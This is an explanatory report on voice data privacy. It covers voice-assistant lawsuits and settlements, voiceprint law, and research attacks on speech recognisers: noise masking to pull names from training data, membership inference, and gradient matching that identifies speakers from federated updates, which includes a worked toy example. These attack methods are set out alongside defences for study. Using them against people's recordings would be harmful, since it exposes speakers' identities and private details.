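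Aggazzotti and colleagues also tried a defence against the attack on wording. A language model paraphrases the transcript before resynthesis and replaces names and other personal details with invented ones. Rewriting about 16 utterances at a time worked better than rewriting each separately, because habits also show in how people divide their speech into sentences. All the paraphrasing models brought the attack close to chance. One of them, Gemma-3-4B, is small enough to run locally, so the transcript does not have to be sent to an outside company. But this attacker had not trained on paraphrased text, and experience with disguised voices suggests that one who had might do better.

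Paraphrasing also changes the content. GPT-5 shortened the average utterance from 9.44 word fragments to 5.55, and its paraphrases scored 0.74 for similarity in meaning, where identical transcripts score 1. That may be acceptable for a researcher who wants the gist of an interview. The result is less useful for training a speech recogniser, because the synthetic voices lack the accents, hesitations and background noise that make recordings of real users valuable.

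## Lawsuits over voice assistants and voiceprints

Amazon, Apple and Google have all faced legal action in the United States over recordings from their voice assistants. All three settled, so no court decided whether they had broken the law. Newer suits, most still at an early stage, concern voiceprints and the use of recordings to train AI.

### What the reviewers heard

In April 2019 Bloomberg reported that Amazon had people listening to Alexa recordings. That July, the Belgian broadcaster VRT NWS reported in *Google employees are eavesdropping, even in your living room* that it had heard more than 1,000 Google Assistant recordings. Nobody had said "Okay Google" in 153 of them, which included bedroom conversations, family rows and professional phone calls. That is about 15% of the total, but the leaked recordings were not a random sample, so this is not an estimate of how often the assistant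 wakes by mistake.

Google employed the reviewers to correct transcripts drafted by software, including details such as coughs. They saw a serial number instead of the user's name, but they looked up unfamiliar names and addresses on Google or Facebook to check the spelling, and often found out who was speaking. VRT NWS traced several speakers from what they had said and played them their recordings.

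Google answered that its language experts reviewed about 0.2% of audio clips and that the work was crucial to products like the Assistant. According to the news site Rappler, it also acknowledged that a "false accept" could make a device record without anyone activating it.

The Guardian reported that Apple's contractors regularly heard medical details, drug deals and couples having sex while reviewing Siri requests. Apple suspended the reviews and apologised on 28 August 2019. In *Improving Siri's privacy protections* (2019), Apple said it had reviewed fewer than 0.2% of requests and wrote that "we haven't been fully living up to our high ideals". At 0.2%, a household making ten requests a day would have about seven reviewed each year.

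Apple promised to stop keeping audio by default and to work to delete accidental recordings. It also promised that only its own employees would listen to audio, and only from users who had opted in. But it kept using computer-generated transcripts to improve Siri without asking users to opt in. Transcripts don't contain the speaker's voice, but their words can still identify the speaker.

### Amazon and children's recordings

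The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department brought their case against Amazon on 31 May 2023. COPPA, a US law, lets online services keep data about children under 13 only for as long as is reasonably necessary. The complaint alleged that Amazon kept children's Alexa recordings indefinitely by default, failed to remove the transcripts from all its databases when parents asked for the recordings to be deleted, and used unlawfully kept data to improve Alexa. The recordings were particularly valuable for training because children's speech differs from adults'.

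Amazon agreed to pay a $25 million civil penalty but, as ZDNET reported, denied breaking the law. The privacy group EPIC (2023) counted more than 800,000 children with their own Alexa profiles. The penalty, which goes to the government, comes to about $31 per child at most.

A federal court entered the order that July. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*, Amazon must delete child profiles that nobody has used for 18 months, unless a parent asks to keep them. If a user or parent has asked Amazon to delete recordings, the order also bars the company from using them to create or improve any data product. Neither agency announced that Amazon must delete or retrain models already trained on such recordings.

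### The Siri and Google Assistant settlements

Users sued Apple soon after the Guardian's report, and the company agreed to pay $95 million. In *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement. It covers US owners of Siri devices whose private communications Apple obtained or shared after an unintended activation between 17 September 2014 and 31 December 2024. The judge's signature is dated 22 September 2025, but *The Courts Granted Final Approval for Apple Siri Litigation for $95 Million*, by the plaintiffs' law firm Lowey, gives the date as 16 October.

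Claimants in Apple's $95 million Siri settlement could ask for up to $20 per device, according to Scientific American's *Is Your Tech Listening?*. Payments began on 23 January 2026, according to *Apple Paid $95 Million Over Siri Secretly Recording You*, from the claims website Open Class Actions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Apple also had to confirm that it had deleted Siri audio from before October 2019. Apple denied that it "did anything improper or unlawful", according to the settlement website, quoted in Axios's *How to claim part of Apple's $95 million Siri lawsuit settlement* (2025). In its 2019 apology, Apple had conceded only that it fell short of its own ideals.

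According to the court-authorised *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlement*, the plaintiffs in the Google case alleged that the company used accidental recordings to improve the Assistant's speech recognition. Google denied every allegation but agreed to pay $68 million to settle.

In December 2022, before the settlement, the court let buyers of Google's devices sue as a group for breach of contract and unfair competition. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval*, it refused to allow group privacy claims by people whom the Assistant had recorded by mistake or whose recordings had gone to human reviewers. The settlement includes these people but gives them less than buyers. A buyer gets four points per device, for up to three devices, without having to show that a device ever recorded anyone by mistake. Someone whose conversation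 Google did record by mistake gets one point.

Judge Beth Labson Freeman gave the settlement final approval on 13 October 2026. About 1.49 million people had filed claims. Rijo expects people in the privacy group to receive between $2 and $10 each, and buyers roughly $18 to $56. About a third of the $68 million, some $22.7 million, goes to the lawyers as fees, and another $1 million covers their expenses. As of 19 October the court had not entered the final judgment, which must happen before anyone is paid.

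### What Illinois and EU law require

Most of the newer voice cases rest on the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), which Illinois passed in 2008. Its Section 15 puts five duties on companies that handle voiceprints:

- They must publish a policy on how long they keep voiceprints, and destroy them once the purpose has ended or three years after the person's last contact, whichever comes first.
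- Before collecting a voiceprint they must tell the person in writing what it is for and how long they will keep it, and get a written release.
- They may not sell voiceprints or otherwise profit from them.
- They may not pass them on without consent, with a few exceptions such as a warrant.
- They must store them with reasonable care.

Individuals can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Since 2024, someone whose voiceprint a company collects repeatedly in the same way can recover only once. If a company negligently collected a customer's voiceprint on twenty calls, the customer could previously have claimed $20,000 but can now claim only $1,000.

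A recording is not in itself a voiceprint, and many of these cases depend on that difference. In *When a voice becomes data*, Yelovets lists as an open question whether a given representation of a voice could identify the speaker. The answer isn't obvious for speech recognition, since even the output of Srivastava and colleagues' ordinary encoder partly revealed who was speaking.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats any recording of an identifiable person as personal data. A company therefore needs a legal basis to process it, must tell people how it uses the recording, and may keep it only as long as the purpose requires. These rules protect guests who never agreed to anything as well as the owner of the smart speaker. A voice becomes biometric data when software processes it in a way that allows or confirms unique identification. If identification is the purpose, the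 GDPR prohibits the processing unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Health information has the same protection, so a recording of a call to a doctor can qualify for it because of the words alone.

The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates Europe's national privacy regulators, said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data from the model is insignificant. Differential privacy can support a claim that a model is anonymous, but federated learning alone cannot.

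### Walmart, Zoom and Meta

Customers sued Walmart in Illinois on 4 August 2026, alleging that AI software makes a voiceprint of everyone who calls customer service so that Walmart can recognise them later. *Walmart faces lawsuit over alleged collection of customers' voice prints* (Robert, 2026) reports that callers hear only that the company may record their call and voice "for business purposes, including fraud prevention". The plaintiffs argue that this is neither written notice nor consent. Walmart did not respond to a request for comment when the suit became public, and the court has not yet ruled.

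Two plaintiffs filed the Zoom case in California on 25 September 2026 over AI Companion, a tool that transcribes and summarises meetings. It allegedly works out who said what by comparing numerical profiles of the participants' voices. *Zoom class action claims AI Companion collects voiceprints without consent* (Richards, 2026) describes how the plaintiffs tried to demonstrate this. They recorded a meeting, then gave the audio and separately recorded, unlabelled voice samples to Scribe, a Zoom product for developers. Scribe allegedly matched each sample to the right person's speech throughout the meeting.

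If the account is accurate, Scribe can recognise a voice across recordings. The test does not show that AI Companion does the same, and for that the plaintiffs rely on Zoom's reported statement that the products share technology. The test also does not show how long Zoom keeps the profiles. A program can tell speakers apart during one meeting and discard its voiceprints afterwards, but under BIPA the company would still need consent to create them. Guests without a Zoom account allegedly saw only a message that AI Companion was on. The parties had not settled by the end of September.

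Two courts ruled differently in suits against Meta over Messenger. In late June 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss a BIPA suit over voiceprints that Meta allegedly collected from Messenger users (MediaPost, *Judge Sides Against Meta In 'Voiceprint' Battle*, 2026). On 15 September, Judge Charles Breyer dismissed a Californian's suit over his own Messenger call. The plaintiff had consented by accepting Meta's terms of service (MediaPost, *Meta Defeats Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'*, 2026).

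The rulings are consistent. The Californian sued under an anti-hacking law, where general permission can defeat the claim, whereas BIPA requires a specific notice and a written release. The June ruling also only allowed the Illinois case to continue. For now, how well a Messenger user's voice is protected depends heavily on the state they live in.

### Suits over training data

In May 2026, journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators in Illinois filed nine related lawsuits over AI training against companies including Apple, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet. They allege that the companies derived voiceprints from publicly available recordings and used them to develop AI systems without notice or consent.

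By August the cases were before seven judges in Chicago, and Apple had asked for a single judge to hear them, according to The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit* (2026). Apple's lawyers argue that the plaintiffs have shown only that their recordings are on the internet and have offered no facts suggesting that Apple trained on them. Meta called the claims incorrect. Yelovets wrote in October that the allegations remained unproven.

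Apple's objection is hard to answer because outsiders rarely know what is in a training set. Plaintiffs in other cases have relied on the companies' own documents. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a woman who phoned a Chipotle restaurant and reached a voice agent made by SoundHound AI. She alleges that the company kept her conversation to improve its models, and she quotes its privacy policy as evidence. Another suit concerns Granola, a meeting assistant that other participants cannot see. Its maker allegedly trains on anonymised meeting data by default under some plans, and only the customer can opt out.

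### What federated learning or differential privacy would have changed

| Complaint | Would federated learning have prevented it? | Would differential privacy have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental recording | No | No |
| Human review | Partly, if the audio stays on the device | No |
| Keeping recordings too long | Partly, by removing one reason to keep them | No, but it limits what a model retains |
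| Creating a voiceprint | No | No |
| Training without consent | No | No, but it limits what a model reveals |

Federated learning and differential privacy apply to training, which happens after an accidental recording is made. A federated system might even train on accidental clips stored on a phone. If the assistant sends requests to a server for transcription, the company receives the audio regardless of how it trains its models.

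Federated learning would not have kept recordings away from contractors as long as Google and Apple needed people to label or check them. Some labels can come from another model or from users' corrections. But Apple's reviewers also checked whether the user had meant to wake Siri, which the phone can't reliably determine, since accidental recordings happen when the phone gets this wrong.

Amazon said it kept children's recordings to respond to commands, let parents review them, and improve speech recognition. Federated learning weakens only the last of these reasons. Differential privacy with a small user-level ε would have limited what the models retained of a child's recordings after the recordings were deleted, though it does not itself delete recordings.

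Walmart and Zoom allegedly made voiceprints to tell people apart. Adding enough noise to hide the speaker would defeat that purpose, and federated learning can train speaker recognition systems as readily as speech recognisers. Keeping the voiceprint on the user's device might help more. In *Barnett v. Apple*, an Illinois appeals court ruled in 2022 that Apple neither possessed nor collected the fingerprint and face data that customers' devices stored locally. That reasoning could extend to voiceprints stored on a phone, but would be hard to apply to those on a call centre's server.

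Neither technique gives a company speakers' consent to use their recordings. Federated learning would do little for the narrators and podcasters, because their recordings were already public. Differential privacy would make a model less likely to reproduce their words or voices, but could also make their case harder to prove. A small ε limits how well anyone can tell from the model alone whether a recording was in the training data. That limit would hinder a plaintiff as much as an attacker, so the plaintiff would need the company's own records of what it trained on.

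## Extracting names from trained speech recognisers

A trained speech recogniser can reveal names from its training recordings to someone who can only send it audio and read the transcripts. Google researchers demonstrated this in 2022 with an attack called noise masking, in which they replaced a name in a recording with noise and the transcript sometimes included the missing name. Other tests measure how much a recogniser has memorised, or try to find out whether a particular recording or speaker was in its training data. These attacks target the finished model, so keeping recordings on users' phones during training would not prevent them.

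### Noise masking

Suppose a hospital trains a recogniser on its doctors' dictation, and one recording contains the sentence "Mister Meyer has Lyme disease". An attacker who guesses the rest of the sentence can say it aloud with a burst of noise in place of the surname. The recogniser should transcribe only the spoken words, but if it has memorised the recording, it may add "Meyer".

In *Extracting Targeted Training Data from ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It*, Amid, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) tried to extract names from a recogniser trained on LibriSpeech audiobooks, treating the names as if they were secrets. They used names that follow the word "mister", which occur in about 9,600 of the training transcripts and 111 of the test transcripts. Software located each of these names in the audio and replaced it, plus a tenth of a second on either side, with silence or one of five noises,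 such as café chatter or music. The team counted how often the recogniser wrote the correct name, and how often it wrote any of the 3,622 names that follow a title in the training data.

| What the attacker sends | Silence: correct name / any name | Other noises: correct name / any name |
|---|---|---|
| Training recordings | 11.8% / 55.2% | 7.9% / 52.2% |
| Training sentences in a synthetic voice | 1.6% / 32.0% | 2.7% / 46.8% |
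| Test recordings | 0.9% / 49.1% | 2.3% / 46.4% |
| Test sentences in a synthetic voice | 1.9% / 35.8% | 2.5% / 47.7% |

The test with the highest figure, 11.8%, requires the original training recordings, and anyone who has those can usually listen to the name. That test is mainly useful to a company checking its own model before release. An outsider is more likely to have a synthetic voice and some sentences resembling the training data. With those, the model produced the correct name 2.5% of the time and some name 47.7% of the time.

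The recogniser had never seen the test sentences, so the 2.5% is not evidence that it memorised particular sentences. It must have filled those gaps with names learned elsewhere, some of which happened to be right. With a synthetic voice, it did hardly better on sentences from the training data, at 2.7%, so an outsider would have learned almost nothing about who was named in a particular recording. Memorisation shows clearly only with the original voices. With silence in the gaps, the recogniser got 11.8% of names right for training recordings and 0.9%, or one name in 111, for test recordings.

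Part of the 11.8% came from the length of the gap, which matched the length of the missing name. When Amid and colleagues used gaps of a fixed length, between 0.1 and 1.5 seconds, the recogniser wrote the correct name 6.0% to 6.5% of the time.

A recogniser that had learned English well would also write some name after "mister". The team used car noise to collect 447 different names, about an eighth of the list, including 42 that never follow "mister" in the training data. The names belong to characters from old novels, so extracting them does no harm, but it would be a privacy problem if they belonged to a clinic's patients.

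OpenAI's Whisper reveals a name without any attack. *The Sound of Silence* (Healy, 2025) describes a bug report that Whisper transcribes silence in Arabic as a credit naming a particular translator. Whisper probably learned this from subtitled videos, because subtitlers often put their credit at the end, over music or silence. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) found that one widely used version wrote words for 61.9% of silent clips and 97.0% of music clips, often stock phrases such as "thank you for watching". Such phrases are probably very common in subtitles, so this behaviour doesn't show that Whisper would reveal a name that appeared only once in its training data.

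### Training a recogniser to leave gaps

Amid and colleagues retrained their recogniser in four ways to see which would stop the attack. The table shows correct names for the original training recordings, and the word error rate (WER) on LibriSpeech's easier and harder test sets.

| Change to the training data | WER, easier / harder | Correct names with silence | Correct names with other noises |
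|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% / 4.5% | 11.8% | 7.9% |
| Silence names that follow a title | 2.1% / 4.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Add background noise | 2.0% / 4.4% | 12.2% | 13.5% |
| Silence one random word per recording | 2.1% / 4.5% | 0.1% | 11.9% |
| Silence a random word and add noise | 2.1% / 4.6% | 0.3% | 5.9% |

Silencing the names in the audio and deleting them from the transcripts stopped the attack almost completely. But the developer has to know in advance what is sensitive and needs a separate filter for each type of secret, such as email addresses.

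Adding background noise, a standard way to make recognisers more robust, made the leak worse, probably because it trains the model to transcribe barely audible words. Silencing random words during training taught the recogniser to write nothing for silence, but didn't help with other noises.

Amid and colleagues describe combining the two methods as a substantial mitigation. With other noises, the combination lowered the rate at which the recogniser produced any name from 52.2% to 21.1%. The rate of correct names fell only from 7.9% to 5.9%, so someone with the original recordings could still recover about three quarters as many correct names as before.

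Training a recogniser to output nothing when no one is speaking can also make it miss real speech. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper whose developers had added recordings without speech to its training data. It wrote words for 16.7% of silent clips, down from 59.5% for the model it was based on, but it recovered only 41.1% of short spoken phrases, down from 68.0%. Zolkepli got better results by also training on synthetic recordings of stock phrases, so that the model learned to transcribe them when someone said them. His best version wrote words for 2.4% of silent clips and recovered 82.7% of spoken phrases, although its WER on English audiobooks rose from 3.5% to 4.1%. He was trying to reduce invented text and did not test whether the method protects secrets.

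### Encoders trained on audio alone

Developers often train the encoder of a large recogniser on audio without transcripts. An encoder that has never seen text might seem unable to reveal a name, but Jagielski, Thakkar and Wang (2024), in *Noise Masking Attacks and Defenses for Pretrained Speech Models*, extracted names from one in three steps:

1. They trained an encoder with 600 million parameters on LibriLight, a large collection of audiobook recordings. This training hides parts of the audio and has the encoder predict a code for each hidden part, so it resembles the attack.
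2. Acting as the attacker, they added a decoder and fine-tuned the encoder on transcribed speech, which turned it into a recogniser.
3. They ran noise masking on this recogniser, using recordings from the encoder's training data.

The transcribed speech came from LibriSpeech, which overlaps with LibriLight, so the recogniser could have learned the names during fine-tuning. To rule this out, the team removed every recording with a name after a title from the fine-tuning data. With five attempts per recording, each using a different noise, they still recovered the correct name for 1.5% to 1.6% of about 1,000 training recordings. With silence instead of noise, the rate was 1.0% to 1.1%. When they left the names in the fine-tuning data, the rate with noise rose to about 2.7%.

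The attack recovered no names from about 80 test recordings. This is weak evidence against lucky guessing, because a 1.5% success rate would produce only about one correct name in 80. Removing the names from the encoder's own training data lowered the rate to between 0% and 0.3%, which is better evidence.

An attacker can also ignore outputs that contain only the audible words. Even then, with silence, only about 8% of the remaining answers were correct, and the attacker would not know which ones.

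Jagielski and colleagues tried several changes to the encoder's training. The two figures for correct names are for LibriSpeech's cleaner and harder recordings.

| Change to the encoder's training | WER | Correct names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 1.6% / 1.5% |
| Remove recordings with names after titles | 4.4% | 0% / 0.3% |
| Add silence | 4.0% | 2.9% / 1.3% |
| Add noise | 4.6% | 0.4% / 0.4% |
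| Add silence and noise | 4.0% | 0.1% / 0.3% |
| Remove repeated 3-word sequences (35% of the data) | 4.0% | 0.6% / 1.1% |
| Remove repeated 4-word sequences (5%) | 3.8% | 1.4% / 0.5% |
| Remove repeated 4-word sequences (10%) | 4.0% | 2.3% / 1.3% |
| Remove repeated 5-word sequences (5%) | 4.0% | 1.6% / 1.3% |

Many of these differences amount to only a few names, so they don't show that adding silence alone made the leak worse. Adding both silence and noise worked best, with almost no correct names extracted and no increase in WER. Removing names worked about as well but raised the WER. To find the names, the team had to transcribe all of LibriLight automatically, and errors in those transcripts probably caused it to miss some.

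Deduplication, which removes repeated passages, reduces memorisation in text models, but it did little here because most names aren't repeated often enough to be removed. Discarding 35% of the data affected at most 5% of the three-word sequences that contained a name. Much shorter training reduced the leak to 0.1–0.2% but raised the word error rate from 3.6% to 8.7%.

None of the changes significantly reduced how often the recogniser wrote any name at all, which stayed between about 10% and 15%. The rate was still 10% to 12% after the team removed names following titles from both stages of training, so the model must have learned names from other contexts, such as first names. How often a recogniser writes any name is therefore a poor measure of whether a defence protects a particular recording.

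People sometimes ask for their data to be removed after a model has been trained, and retraining the whole model for each request would take a lot of computation. Liu (2025), in *Unlearning LLM-Based Speech Recognition Models*, proposes a less computationally intensive way to remove memorised examples from recognisers built on large language models, and reports that it worked on LibriSpeech with little loss of accuracy.

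### Telling memorisation from good recognition

Noise masking finds secrets only in predictable places, such as after "mister". A more general test would check whether a recogniser transcribes its training recordings more accurately than other recordings. The results would be hard to interpret, because a good recogniser transcribes nearly all clear speech correctly, whether or not it was trained on the recording, and some recordings are easier to transcribe than others.

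Canaries, the artificial training examples used in audits, avoid part of this problem. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) introduced a measure called exposure for them. Researchers insert a canary into the training data and create a large set R of similar examples that they leave out. They then rank the canary against the examples in R by how well the model handles it:

exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank

With 20,000 examples in R, a canary in the middle of the ranking has an exposure of 1, and one in first place has 14.3, the maximum. Each additional point halves the rank. *The Secret Sharer* showed that models often memorise rare details while their performance on new data is still improving, so stopping training early doesn't prevent memorisation.

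In *Unintended Memorization in Large ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It*, Wang, Thakkar and Mathews (2023) first tried canaries made of seven random common words, read by a synthetic voice. Exposure was low because even a model that had not been trained on the canaries transcribed them well, so memorising them could improve the transcription only slightly.

The researchers then made the synthetic voice speak four times as fast. A model that had not trained on these canaries got nearly every character wrong, so an accurate transcript meant that a model had memorised the canary. When the training data contained 16 copies of a sped-up canary, its exposure in a 600-million-parameter model was almost always the maximum. A follow-up paper, *Efficiently Train ASR Models that Memorize Less and Perform Better* (Wang, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024), reported an average exposure of 4.8 for canaries inserted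 only once, which corresponds to a rank of about 720 out of 20,000.

"Once" means once in the dataset, which the model goes over many times. In the follow-up, 128 processor cores each handled four recordings per step for 20,000 steps, or about 10 million recordings counting repeats. LibriSpeech has roughly 281,000 training recordings, so the model was trained on each one about 36 times.

### Clipping without noise

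To reduce memorisation, Wang and colleagues clipped gradients as in differentially private training, but did not add noise. Clipping each recording's gradient separately, known as per-example clipping, is slow because the software has to compute and store each gradient, while ordinary training only needs averages.

Per-core clipping needs fewer computing resources than clipping each recording's gradient separately. Large models train on many processor cores at once, and each core already averages the gradients of its own recordings (four in this experiment). The software clips only that average. The table shows the results of the 2023 experiments on LibriSpeech.

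| Model | Clipping | WER | Training steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million parameters | None | 4.44% | 2.50 |
| | Per-example | 4.95% | 1.74 |
| | Per-core | 4.57% | 2.55 |
| 600 million parameters | None | 4.00% | 2.03 |
| | Per-example | 4.09% | 0.95 |
| | Per-core | 3.87% | 1.96 |

Per-example clipping lowered exposure to about 1 even for canaries with 16 copies, but it halved the training speed of the larger model. Per-core clipping protected frequently repeated canaries less well, but had almost no effect on speed and improved the larger model's WER from 4.00% to 3.87%. The follow-up also found an improvement, with average WER over three runs falling from 3.99% to 3.80%. Clipping may improve WER by limiting the effect of unusual recordings such as music or foreign speech.

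Per-core clipping also improved recognisers for Google's voice search, typically by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points. But those models were trained with 8 to 32 recordings per core, and Wang and colleagues tested memorisation only with four. The protection weakens as the number of recordings per core grows, because each recording has less effect on the average and clipping does less to limit that effect. The privacy result therefore may not apply to the voice search models.

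Clipping without noise gives no meaningful differential privacy guarantee. As with secure aggregation, an attacker who knows all the other contributions can subtract them from the total and recover the remaining one exactly. Low exposure shows only that one test found little memorisation, and a better attack might find more. Google researchers have trained large speech models with both clipping and noise, which does give a guarantee.

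### Was this recording in the training data?

Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on a particular recording or speaker. The answer can itself be sensitive, for example if everyone in the dataset has the same illness. The same test could also help people like the Illinois narrators find out whether a company used their recordings.

In *Improving Membership Inference in ASR Model Auditing with Perturbed Loss Features*, Teixeira, Pizzi and colleagues (2024) used a common method in which the attacker trains a practice model on similar data, learns how that model's behaviour differs between recordings it was and wasn't trained on, and looks for the same differences in the target model. The target was a recogniser trained on 300 hours of LibriSpeech. Half of the recordings in each test came from the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

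| Practice model | What the attacker sees | Accuracy for recordings | Training recordings found with 1% false alarms | Accuracy for speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same design as the target | Transcripts and confidence scores | 70.1% | 5.6% | 77.1% |
| Same design as the target | Full model | 86.6% | 12.8% | 79.7% |
| Different design | Transcripts and confidence scores | 61.3% | 2.6% | 64.3% |
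| Different design | Full model | 69.8% | 6.0% | 61.8% |

In every case the attacker also needs the correct transcript of the recording. The speaker test used recordings that the model had not trained on, so someone who has only other recordings of a speaker can still use it to find out that the speaker's voice was in the training data. For an accusation in court, the false alarm rate matters more than accuracy. Even with full access to the model, an auditor who accepts one false accusation per hundred innocent cases finds only about one in eight of the training recordings.

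Some speakers can also remain easy to detect even when an attack's average accuracy is low. *Evaluating the Vulnerability of End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Models* tested strong regularisation, a general way to discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely. It reduced the attack's overall accuracy to almost 50%, but the attacker could still identify training recordings from a quarter of the speakers with high precision.

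Miao (2019) reports an accuracy above 80% in a trial on the iPhone's Siri. Apple doesn't publish whose recordings it used to train Siri, so that figure is harder to check than results for a model trained in a laboratory.

Tests on newer models that accept sound and answer in text have produced weaker results. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models*, tested Audio Flamingo 3, whose developers disclose its training data. They measured how often an attack ranked a random training recording above a random outside one, where guessing gives 50%. The attack scored 93.8% on LibriSpeech, but a simple classifier that never used the model scored 99.8% using only differences in sound between LibriSpeech's training and test recordings. On a collection of financial calls without such differences, the attack scored 51.9%.

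Dong and colleagues also argue that these models memorise the link between a voice and its words, because the attack dropped to chance when they replaced the original voice with a synthetic one. This evidence is thin, because a synthetic voice would also erase differences in sound that can be detected without the model. The largest drop for speech, from 62.0% to 48.4%, was on recordings from the European Parliament, where the classifier that ignored the model had scored 66.7%.

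In *AudioTrace*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by collecting 1,285 YouTube recordings from 2026 and fine-tuning three models on a randomly chosen half or so of them. On the same measure, their attack scored at most 60% when the attacker had only the recording. When the attacker also had the questions and answers that the developers had paired with the recording, the score rose to about 82% for two of the models. A podcaster would have the recording but normally not the developers' questions.

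*Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (2025) found that signals from single recordings were unreliable for telling whether a recording was used in training, but that combining them over even a fairly small collection gave statistically significant evidence. Those models generate audio rather than transcribe it, so the result may not hold for speech recognisers.

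### From audiobooks to private speech

None of these experiments extracted a name from private users' recordings, and tests on audiobooks probably overstate the risk. The same reader can repeat a character's name throughout a book, and a recogniser may train on each LibriSpeech recording dozens of times. Companies have far more data and may train on it only a few times.

In *Detecting Unintended Memorization in Language-Model-Fused ASR* (2022), Huang, Chien and colleagues tested a more realistic case at Google. They trained a language model on transcripts of about 300 million utterances from sources including voice search, phone calls and YouTube, then joined it to a production-grade recogniser. Training covered about 820 million examples, so each utterance appeared fewer than three times on average. They inserted the canaries, which were sequences of six random letters, only into the language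 model's text.

To test a sequence, the team synthesised the first part clearly and added noise to the rest. If the recogniser transcribed the whole sequence perfectly, they concluded that it had been in the training data. For canaries inserted once, 58% of these conclusions were correct, compared with 50% for guessing. For canaries inserted eight times, about 80% were correct, and the test found about half of the canaries. Memorisation was detectable even at this scale, but an attacker would need to know or guess the right sequence before testing it.

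Per-example clipping also reduced memorisation here. Without it, the recogniser's word error rate (WER) on canaries inserted once was 15.5% lower, in relative terms, than with a language model trained on different random sequences. The strictest clipping reduced this advantage to 3.6% and left the WER on voice search at about 6.3%.

Private speech could be more vulnerable than audiobooks. People repeat the same names, so someone who often tells their phone to call Doctor Meyer may put dozens of copies of that name into the training data. Commands to a phone are also more predictable than sentences in a novel, so an attacker can more easily guess the words around a name.

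## Identifying speakers from federated model updates

In federated learning, recordings stay on users' phones, but the updates that the phones send can reveal who was speaking. Google researchers showed this for speech recognition in 2021 by reconstructing a recording's audio features from a gradient and matching them to a speaker. Other attacks skip the reconstruction and infer a speaker's identity, accent or age directly from the changes to the model. All of these attacks require access to the updates, so the most likely attacker is whoever operates the server.

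The speech attacks in this section assume an "honest-but-curious" server, whose operator runs the training correctly but analyses the updates that arrive. A malicious operator could extract more by altering the model before sending it to phones. *TIGER* (2026) points out that phones may detect this by inspecting the model, and *Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes a statistical check that a phone can run before training.

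### Gradient matching

A gradient depends on the recording that produced it. Someone who knows the model can therefore search for an input that would produce the same gradient:

1. The attacker starts with a random guess at the audio features.
2. The attacker computes the gradient that this guess would produce.
3. The attacker measures how far it is from the gradient that the phone sent.
4. The attacker changes the guess, keeps changes that reduce the distance, and repeats.

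A toy model adds two audio features together. Ana's recording has the features (2, 1), so the model outputs 3. The correct output is 1, so the error is 2. If training minimises half the squared error, the gradient is the error times the features, so Ana's phone sends the gradient 2 × (2, 1) = (4, 2). The attacker knows the model and the correct output, but not the features.

- The guess (1, 1) has an error of 1 and the gradient (1, 1), at a distance of 3.2 from Ana's.
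- The guess (2, 2) has an error of 3 and the gradient (6, 6), at a distance of 4.5, so the attacker discards it.
- The guess (2, 1) has the gradient (4, 2), at a distance of 0.

Researchers first used gradient matching in 2019, on images. Speech is harder because recordings and transcripts vary in length, and a real search has many unknowns.

### From a gradient to a speaker

In *A Method to Reveal Speaker Identity in Distributed ASR Training*, Dang, Thakkar and colleagues (2021) attacked DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser with 47 million parameters trained with CTC. Attacks on images use calculus to improve a guess at the original input, but with CTC this takes too much computation. The team instead tried 128 small random changes to the guess at each step and applied the ones that brought its gradient closer to the gradient from the real recording. To save time, they compared only the gradients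 of the last layer, which has about 60,000 parameters.

In a talk about the work, Dang and colleagues gave the example of a 1.2-second recording of "you can't stay here". The recording is represented as 59 columns of 26 numbers, so the attacker has to find 1,534 values. The search took about 20,000 steps and three hours.

The search recovers audio features, not sound. To find the speaker, the team computed a voiceprint from these features and compared it with the voiceprints of 2,484 LibriSpeech speakers, each made from five other recordings of that person. They tested 600 recordings, each one to four seconds long.

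| Features used | Correct speaker ranked first | Correct speaker in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 42% | 57% |
| Reconstructed from gradients | 34% | 51% |
| Reconstructed, recordings of 3.5 to 4 seconds only | 24% | 37% |

A random guess would be right 0.04% of the time. The voiceprint software was right only 42% of the time on the original features, so better software would probably have identified more speakers from the reconstructions too.

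The attacker has to know what the person said and how long the recording is. Dang and colleagues tested this on 20 short recordings on which the attack had already worked well. With the correct transcript and length, the attack ranked the right speaker first 90% of the time. With a wrong transcript, it never ranked the right speaker first. Misjudging the length by one column reduced the rate to 55–60%, and misjudging it by ten reduced it to 20–35%.

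An attacker is more likely to know the transcript of a voice assistant recording than of an audiobook, because people repeat the same short commands. The attacker could try a list of common phrases and keep the one whose gradient best matches the observed gradient. The gradient may also reveal part of the transcript. In *Revealing and Protecting Labels in Distributed Training* (2021), Dang, Thakkar and colleagues recovered training labels from gradients. Their method worked for speech recognition and made existing reconstruction attacks more effective.

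A bigger weakness of the experiment is that it used an untrained recogniser with random parameters. *CENSOR* (2025), a study of attacks on image models, concludes that these attacks are a threat mostly during the first few passes over the training data. Developers rarely use federated learning to train a recogniser from scratch, because that barely works. They usually start with a seed model already trained on central data, and its gradients may reveal less.

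### Dropout and noise

Dang and colleagues tested two defences. The first was dropout, a standard training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step so that the model doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. The attacker doesn't know which units were off when the phone computed its gradient, so even a perfect guess at the features gives a different gradient. The second was the clipping and noise used in DP-SGD.

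| Defence | Speaker ranked first | Speaker in the top five | WER, easier / harder test set |
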